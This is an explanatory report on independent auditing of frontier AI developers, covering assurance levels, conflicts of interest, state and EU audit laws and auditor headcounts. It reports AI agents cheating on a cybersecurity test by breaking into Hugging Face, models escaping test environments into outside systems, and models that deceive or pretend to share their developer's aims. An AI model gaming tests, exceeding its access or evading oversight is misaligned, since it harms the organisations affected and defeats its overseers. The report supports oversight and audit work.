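# Independent AI auditors: whether there are enough, and how ties to AI companies and shared funders affect their independence

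## What AI auditors do and what makes them independent

An AI auditor is an outside party that checks an AI developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence about how dangerous a new model might be, and how carefully its maker has handled it, is inside those companies. They could publish more of it than they do, but not all of it, because some details would help attackers, some are trade secrets, and many make sense only to experts. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading books that the public never sees and publishing an opinion on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what an equivalent for AI would involve. Several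 contributors to the paper work for evaluators, a certification company or an insurance firm that might gain business from such a regime, but the paper's vocabulary is useful even to someone who dislikes the plan.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. In a certification, a recognised body attests that an organisation or product conforms to a published standard, usually for a fixed term, and can withdraw the certificate. The *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), from ForHumanity, a charity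 that writes audit rules for AI, has separate headings for accredited certification bodies, the period of validity and withdrawal.

An audit differs from other evaluations mostly in that it judges a system against a standard. Evaluators can measure how well a model writes malicious code without having a view on how well it should. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said that evaluations presented as audits will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Outsiders do at least four kinds of work that people call auditing or evaluation, and the skills required differ considerably.

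Testing a model is the most familiar kind of audit work. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and studies its responses to learn what it can do (such as write a working exploit), what it tends to do (such as deceive its user), or whether its safeguards hold against someone trying to break them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, says that repeating a developer's tests takes technical knowledge of AI systems, a grasp of statistics, and expertise in the hazard itself, such as biology for biological weapons or computer security for hacking. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over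 AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested.

Reviewing a company's own risk report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The developer argues that its model poses little risk, and the reviewer checks the reasoning from the test results to that conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers typically look for circular arguments, absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence, and assumptions that attackers will not try simple tricks. Reviewers need knowledge of the hazard, experience with structured safety arguments, and enough independence to challenge the developer's assumptions. They cannot learn from documents alone how a safeguard performs under stress, because the documents describe only how it should work.

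Auditing compliance with a safety plan means checking whether the company did what it promised. If the plan requires certain tests and a named executive's approval before any release, the auditor collects release checklists and decision records, reruns a sample of the tests, and interviews staff about how decisions are made in practice. This work requires the skills of an accountant or safety inspector, but the team also needs engineers who can judge the quality of the tests. Because a developer can comply fully with a weak plan, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own commitments.

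Certifying a management system requires the least knowledge of AI. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and internal checks an organisation uses to manage something such as information security, for which ISO 27001 is the best-known standard. The certifier needs to know the standard and how to sample evidence that the organisation meets it. A company could therefore hold a security certificate and still release a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of auditing mature, along with SOC 2, a related type of report on a company's security controls, and note that some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors. Outside checks on dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are much less developed.

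### Who does the work

Specialist evaluators do most of the outside model testing that involves privileged access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that act on computers by themselves. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive. Transluce, another nonprofit, emphasises evaluations of models' internal workings, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

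Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their pre-release tests have found faults that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine states and the European Union. The network dates from November 2024, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

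Consulting and accounting firms have staff, procedures and long experience with confidential records. Anthropic chose one of them, Accenture, as an evaluator in September 2026. Certification bodies check organisations against published standards and issue certificates. Their experience is mainly in product safety and information security. Some American lawmakers want a further category, the independent verification organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a licensed expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific safety criteria. A specialist evaluator or a consulting firm could become one.

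### How independence fails

Auditors lose their independence in a few recurring ways.

- The auditor has a financial stake in the developer. A former employee who leads an audit while still holding the company's shares could lose money by reporting a fault serious enough to delay a release.
- The auditor depends on the client's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a firm which audits nobody else would owe each client a large part of its income.
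- The auditor reviews its own work. Goodfire, a company that will help OpenAI debug models during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, would do so if OpenAI later hired it to judge whether those models were safe.
- The auditor is too familiar with the people under audit. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies and that some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.
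- The auditor depends on the developer for access. METR has also acknowledged that its work with unreleased models, and the computing it gets without paying the full cost, give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

Accountants would recognise most of this list. *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, aCOWtancy's study notes for accountancy students, lists self-interest (which covers both shares and fees), self-review, familiarity, and advocacy, where the accountant promotes a client's position until objectivity suffers. AI auditing differs most in its dependence on access. In 2026, frontier developers can mostly go without an auditor if they disliked the last one's opinion, while a company that must by law have its accounts audited cannot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) gathers earlier research on how developers decide who receives access to their models and in what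 form, and how researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

A tie of this kind is a conflict of interest, but having one does not mean that the auditor is biased. Accountants distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if its judgement is unbiased, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt this. Appearance matters because nobody can directly observe whether an auditor's judgement is biased. Readers of an AI audit usually cannot redo the work either, because the evidence is confidential, so they have little to judge it by except the auditor's ties and reputation.

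METR shows how hard it is to infer bias from an auditor's ties to AI companies. It takes no payment from them and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that the organisation sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions. Either careful editing or worry about being invited back could explain these choices, and an outsider cannot tell which did.

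Professional codes therefore allow some ties. The IFA's *Code of Ethics*, which binds members of a British accountancy body, requires accountants to identify threats, judge how serious they are, and reduce them to an acceptable level, by safeguards among other means. In AI, there is also a practical reason to allow some ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Banning every tie would leave audits to those who know least about the subject, and an auditor without ties can still be wrong.

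It seems reasonable to trust an auditor less the larger its ties to the company it audits, and to discount its favourable findings more than its harsh ones, which run against its interest. For example, Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. These ties are not evidence that Accenture's tests are poor, but a clean report from Accenture will persuade fewer sceptics than the same report from a firm that does no other business with Anthropic.

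### The AI Assurance Levels

How far an audit should be trusted depends partly on the auditor's independence and partly on the depth of the work. Two auditors may both report that they found no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks running queries and the other spent two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the developer, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

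| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Who audits | Rough cost | Ready when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Responses from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | One evaluator or small team that discloses its conflicts | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; safety documents; decision records; staff interviews | Accredited evaluators with varied income, cooling-off periods and disclosed terms | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
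| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Several accredited auditors whose pay comes from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

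The main divide in the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because the two lower levels offer little protection against a company that sets out to deceive, for instance by hiding a training run. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and can catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests or glaring gaps between policy and paperwork. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, which exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and should hold up even if a well-resourced developer cheats at every opportunity. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the costs as very uncertain, and its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume heavy investment soon.

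They also wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. In such an audit, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. There was no accepted set of criteria, and developers took part voluntarily. Evaluators tested models but seldom looked at how a company made decisions, and an update could invalidate their results within days.

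Yet the same paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, while acknowledging that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit. These statements are not entirely consistent. They most likely mean that a few engagements had reached the lowest level, but the broad, routine practice in the definition did not yet exist.

### From informal tests to a demand for auditors

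The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. When others began to describe this work as auditing, METR objected: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered all of the work, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the findings influence a release. The testers also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and they never saw the final public version.

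More tests followed in 2024 and 2025. Most were done in partnership with the developer, but a few, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, were done with no company involved. By October 2025, outsiders had begun to examine developers' arguments as well as their models. That month METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and a summary of its advice on OpenAI's safety experiments for the gpt-oss model. In December several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

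Demand for independent AI auditors rose suddenly in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped from test environments into other organisations' systems. In September, both companies promised to bring outside evaluators into their organisations, and executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described these evaluators as having been a quiet part of the industry two months earlier. Illinois had meanwhile passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.

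By November, METR had six researchers working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Such access matches or exceeds much of what AAL-2 calls for. AAL-2 also calls for accredited evaluators, who are harder to supply because, as Kalkar and colleagues wrote that month, the bodies that would accredit them are still in their early stages.

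## Establishing what the laws require of auditors

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, as Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois was the first American state to require them of frontier developers. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. New York doesn't require audits either, but it makes developers assess and disclose their own risks. The European Union relies on a voluntary code, which lets a developer go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it cannot find one.

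| Instrument | Who needs an audit, of what, from when | Who is qualified | Ties that disqualify | If no auditor is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million; compliance with the Act's safety-plan and disclosure rules; yearly from January 1, 2028 | A third party with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier-safety experts | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result | No exception; penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
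| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register from January 1, 2029 | Registered auditors whose team has the necessary skills | Interests or relationships likely to impair independence; reviewing one's own work; some recent or prospective jobs with the client | No consequence |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; criteria for IVOs due by January 1, 2028 | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs | Operational or management dependence on the client; pay that depends on the result | No consequence |
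| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Nobody; brings forward the state's deadlines to 2027 | Adds no test | Adds none | No consequence |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody; developers assess and disclose their own risks | No test for auditors | None | No consequence |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies that signed the Code; outside testing of models with systemic risk; the Act's duties began in August 2025 | Evaluators with expertise in the hazard, testing experience and adequate security | The evaluator must be external and independent | The developer may proceed after an early search, allowing for the extra uncertainty |

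### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The duty applies only if the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that crosses the threshold after that has 90 days to comply. The engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed, details the duty, but anyone drafting a contract should work from the final Public Act.

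The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This safety plan must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of its weights, and the risks of using it inside the company. The same section specifies the reports that must accompany each new model and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported its incidents on time. The company decides most of what its plan contains, so Brundage and colleagues' worry that a company could fully comply with a weak plan applies directly to Illinois.

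One of the ten subjects is how the company uses third parties to assess its models' risks and safeguards. A developer may therefore hire an evaluator to test its models and an auditor to check its compliance. The Act does not stop one organisation from doing both jobs, even though it would then be auditing a process it took part in.

The competence test is loose. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The Act does not specify how many such people the auditor needs, how long it must have worked with them, or whether they must take part in the audit. An accounting firm that once brought in two specialists for a short project could argue that it qualifies. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American financial auditors have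 standards by that name, but nobody has written an accepted equivalent for frontier AI. In a Korea Times opinion piece, James and Chase Malackowski correctly object that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for the profession it now requires, though they also co-founded an AI assurance company that could fill this gap.

The Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either party "has a financial interest in the other party", but does not define "financial interest". The developer may pay the auditor, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The Act does not require a cooling-off period or a change of auditor after some years, limit how much of an auditor's revenue may come from a developer, or ban auditors from reviewing their own work. Because the independence rule refers only to the developer and the auditor, it does not clearly cover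 a stake in the developer held by one of the auditor's employees or by its main donor.

Some of these ties should still become public. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must give its reasons as far as those concerns permit. A developer would struggle to justify redacting an auditor's shareholding on any of those grounds. The developer must send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so the state may not see the full report either.

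The Act gives the auditor broad access to company materials. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the Act. In return, the company may require confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and make the auditor read documents on its premises.

The Act makes no exception for a year in which no qualified auditor is available or willing. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a company that had searched for an auditor in good faith might pay little, but the Act does not guarantee a low penalty. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million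 or more, so even the maximum penalty for a first violation could be less than the cost of the audit.

A developer may also declare that it will follow federal requirements for independent audits instead of Illinois's, if Congress or a federal agency adopts requirements that are at least substantially equivalent and Illinois designates them.

### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) give the enacted texts and earlier drafts. AB 1405 requires auditors to register and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary upper tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It explicitly does not require companies to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state.

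From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring how well a model writes malicious code would usually fall outside this definition, because the test concerns the model rather than the company's controls. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the term as an audit of whether a system met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements, which would have covered more of specialist evaluators' work.

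Registration mostly involves paperwork. The auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. Nobody examines its competence in advance, and the state must post a notice that registration is no endorsement. Once registered, the auditor must put together a team with the necessary skills and observe several rules on independence:

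- It may not audit a client if a financial interest, a business or job tie, or any other relationship between them could be expected, on a reasonable view, to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
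- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

Legislators weakened these rules as the bill advanced. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law allows a member of the audit team to apply for a job with the client the day after finishing the work. The earlier version also prohibited the audit if the client had employed the auditor in the preceding year, whereas the final one only keeps certain individuals off the team.

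AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's own rules, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency that runs the registry, investigates complaints against them. An accounting firm and another kind of auditor with identical ties to a developer could therefore face different independence tests.

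SB 813 leaves most of its standards to the Government Operations Agency, which must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the grounds for losing that status. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on its findings. An IVO must also report each year on changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence. These reports could make an auditor's donors public, which nothing in the Illinois Act does systematically.

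Drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to pay for audits they did not need. An early draft gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news service, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the phrase is unclear. The change better protects plaintiffs from perfunctory audits, but it also gives developers less reason to hire auditors.

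### The California order and the November report

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, nine days after the two laws. It moves publication of the IVO criteria up from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. The new deadline for the auditor registry is unclear, because the Mondaq analysis gives May 1, 2027 in one place and December 1, 2027 in another. The earlier date is the safer one for auditors to plan around. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

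The order also gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes two proposals for study that directly concern auditors, neither of which the order itself imposed. One would require frontier developers to house an IVO on site for regular audits. The other would require verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file with the state.

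The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor released it two days later, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Its outside advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The advisers favour the audit duty that the September laws left out. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the summary of the recommendations in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

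Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers choose them. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. Taxing audit fees is an odd choice if the aim is to enlarge a small profession, although companies of this size would hardly notice the cost.

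According to UA.News, the proposal would have IVOs turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their findings unredacted. Under the engrossed text, Illinois officials will have no right to unredacted findings. But the recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and members could not introduce bills before December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention mandatory audits in his statement as quoted by CalMatters.

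### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the amended Act, California's earlier frontier law and parts of the EU AI Act as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Developers can hire outsiders to help with this, but Latham & Watkins find no New York equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement. New York or California could copy the Illinois audit clause with little redrafting, because the three states' frontier laws share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

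The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to sign it that summer. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need significant expertise in the hazard, experience testing models, and adequate information security. They do not sign an opinion on whether the company has kept its promises.

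The Code excuses a developer from outside testing in two situations. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. The second is when the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. In the second situation, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

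Europe and Illinois thus place the burden of an evaluator shortage on different people. An Illinois developer can be fined because of a shortage it did not cause. Under the European Code, the public bears the risk of an untested model, and developers have little reason to help new evaluators enter the market. The Code's exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but open to abuse. A company could issue a public call with access so limited, or confidentiality terms so strict, that no serious evaluator would reply. Regulators would have to examine the terms of the call as well as how long it stayed open.

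### Bills, pledges and the White House Accord

None of the requirements below was binding in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to developers above set size thresholds and use licensed assessors. It would also order a yearly study of the market for assessors. Illinois requires a yearly state report on safety incidents but no count of auditors. A regular count would help lawmakers notice a shortage before developers started missing their deadlines.

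Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would let more organisations start work quickly, and academic groups might benefit most because they have little money for compliance. But the government would lack the simplest way to remove an auditor that had become too close to its clients. People disagree about whether private assessors can do this job well even with a licence.

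The pledges of September 2026 mainly concerned access. Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's wider call for a slowdown, and OpenAI made a similar promise on access. A pledge gives an outsider no legal standing to object if a company later narrows access or picks a friendlier evaluator.

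On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

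The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, which ties disqualify one, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A signatory could hire a firm in which it owned shares, keep the report private and still claim to have honoured the accord. The accord suggests that it may make sense to write the four steps into law over time. The Illinois Act allows a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so the accord could hardly qualify in its present form.

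### A test case: an evaluator with a past research agreement

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator signed a research agreement with a frontier developer in mid-2027. The developer paid no fee but gave the nonprofit computing credits and free access to an unreleased model. The two organisations designed a test for deceptive behaviour, which the developer wrote into its safety plan. One of the nonprofit's researchers spent several months in the developer's offices. The agreement ended in June 2028, and in January 2029 the developer wants to hire the nonprofit to audit its compliance with Illinois and California law.

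In Illinois, the nonprofit would have little trouble showing expertise in frontier safety. Its auditing experience is more doubtful, because people do not learn to sample decision records or assess internal controls by testing models. Hiring an experienced auditor to lead the work would probably be enough, because the Act does not require any particular qualification.

It is harder to say whether the nonprofit has a "financial interest" in the developer. Read narrowly, the phrase covers shares, loans or a claim on profits, and the nonprofit has none of these. Read broadly, it could include any continuing benefit with a cash value, such as unspent computing credits. As an example of the sums involved, *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of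 their models, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Credits that an auditor uses up in the audit look like a cost of the service, which the developer may cover, but credits that it can keep for its own research look more like a gift.

The hope of another research agreement probably doesn't count as a financial interest. Every paid auditor hopes to return the following year, so counting that hope would disqualify them all, yet the Act expressly permits paid audits. The ban is also written in the present tense and applies to a party that "has" an interest. If the credits are spent and nothing else is owed, the nonprofit is probably eligible.

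The Malackowskis read the Act more strictly, writing in The Korea Times that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers and that this is the one arrangement the statute forbids. But the engrossed text does not mention research relationships. A research agreement could create a financial interest, such as when a nonprofit evaluator receives royalties, but an agreement without continuing payments or benefits need not. The Malackowskis' reading would disqualify many specialists who might compete with a company like theirs. A court could still adopt that reading, and until the attorney general or a judge interprets "financial interest", a cautious developer may avoid evaluators with research ties.

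California's wording is broader and leads to a different result. AB 1405 covers a business or other "relationship" as well as a financial interest, so whether the credits have a cash value matters little. The test is whether the tie "would reasonably be expected to impair" the nonprofit's independence. The law does not specify whose expectations apply or when a finished collaboration stops counting. An agreement that ended seven months earlier might pass if it was small but fail if it had supported half of the nonprofit's research.

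The joint test is a bigger obstacle. To audit compliance with the safety plan, the nonprofit would have to judge an assessment that it helped to create. AB 1405 prohibits this if the nonprofit "materially designed" the assessment "for the auditee". Both phrases are open to interpretation. If the nonprofit had published the test for anyone to use and the developer had adopted it later, the test would arguably not have been designed for the developer. But the two worked on it together under a contract, and the developer put it directly into its plan, so the nonprofit is probably barred from any audit that covers the test.

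The researcher who worked in the developer's offices poses less of a problem. AB 1405 keeps people off the audit team if the client "employed" them in a relevant job during the previous 12 months. A researcher who stayed on the nonprofit's payroll was probably not the developer's employee, whatever access they had. Even if a regulator disagreed, the nonprofit could assign someone else to the audit.

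If the nonprofit also wanted to become an IVO, it would have to satisfy the criteria under SB 813, including the one about "operational or management dependence". The agency has until May 2027 to decide whether an evaluator is operationally dependent on a developer when it cannot do its research without free access to that developer's models. Counting reliance on access and computing as dependence could exclude many of the organisations with the most relevant experience. Nearly every specialist will pass if the criterion covers only cases where the developer runs the evaluator's systems or chooses its managers. The agency's decision will affect the number of eligible auditors more than most of the rules that legislators wrote.

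The nonprofit is therefore probably eligible in Illinois and probably barred in California, on the same facts. An evaluator that hopes to audit a developer in 2028 or 2029 can reduce the uncertainty by returning unspent credits when a collaboration ends, and by publishing its tests instead of designing them for one company's safety plan. A developer that wants a particular evaluator as its auditor should settle whether the evaluator would be eligible before offering it a research agreement.

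## Estimating whether there are enough auditors

From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer that goes without its yearly audit, even if the developer searched hard for an auditor. Checking five frontier developers against their own safety plans once a year would take about four full-time people, or 11 if each check took three times as much work as expected. Deep investigations of each developer's main risks would take about 44 people, and probably more. The four specialist evaluators with published headcounts employ at most about 140 people, many of whom do research, build software or run the office. There are probably enough people for the yearly check, provided that they work for organisations able to sign an audit, but too few for deep audits of every major risk.

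### The specialist evaluators

The specialists are small but growing. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and has since added about one person a month at most. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks (standard tests) of how well models do professional tasks, began 2026 with eight people and had almost quadrupled by October, CNBC reports. In the spring of 2026, Transluce had 15 people and was hiring to reach 30. By September it was aiming for more than 40 within a year, according to its job advert *People Operations Manager* (2026). Apollo Research opened a San Francisco office and wanted at least ten people there by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

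| Evaluator | Latest headcount | Date | Main work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time, including 25 technical staff | October and November 2026 | Loss of control over AI agents | CNBC; METR |
| Apollo Research | About 35 in Europe and 3 in San Francisco | Mid-2026 and May 2026 | Models that deceive | Apollo Research; Apollo Research |
| Vals AI | About 30 | October 2026 | Benchmarks of professional tasks | CNBC |
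| Transluce | 20 | September 2026 | Tools for examining models | Transluce |

The total is a poor guide to how many audits these organisations could do. METR has 25 technical staff, and its six researchers inside Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number. Sending six to each of five developers would take 30 researchers, and METR also needs its technical staff for measurement research and incident investigations.

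Apollo would have to take people off other work too. In May it ranked tests of current models as its second priority, behind research on how models come to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims their developer did not intend. One Apollo team builds Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for the companies that use them, and another works on policy. Apollo has since agreed to a large assessment at OpenAI, so evaluation may have become a higher priority again.

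Vals AI's staff are the least relevant of the four. The company's benchmarks can help a business choose a model, but would do little to help an auditor judge whether a developer had followed its safety plan.

Other evaluators add to the supply, though some are already busy with government work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats. SecureBio already had a contract for similar tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It belongs to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation that employs 11 leaders and operations staff besides its technical team, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. METR also has a contract with the AI Office and is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute. Counting public testing programmes and private evaluators separately would therefore count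 some people twice.

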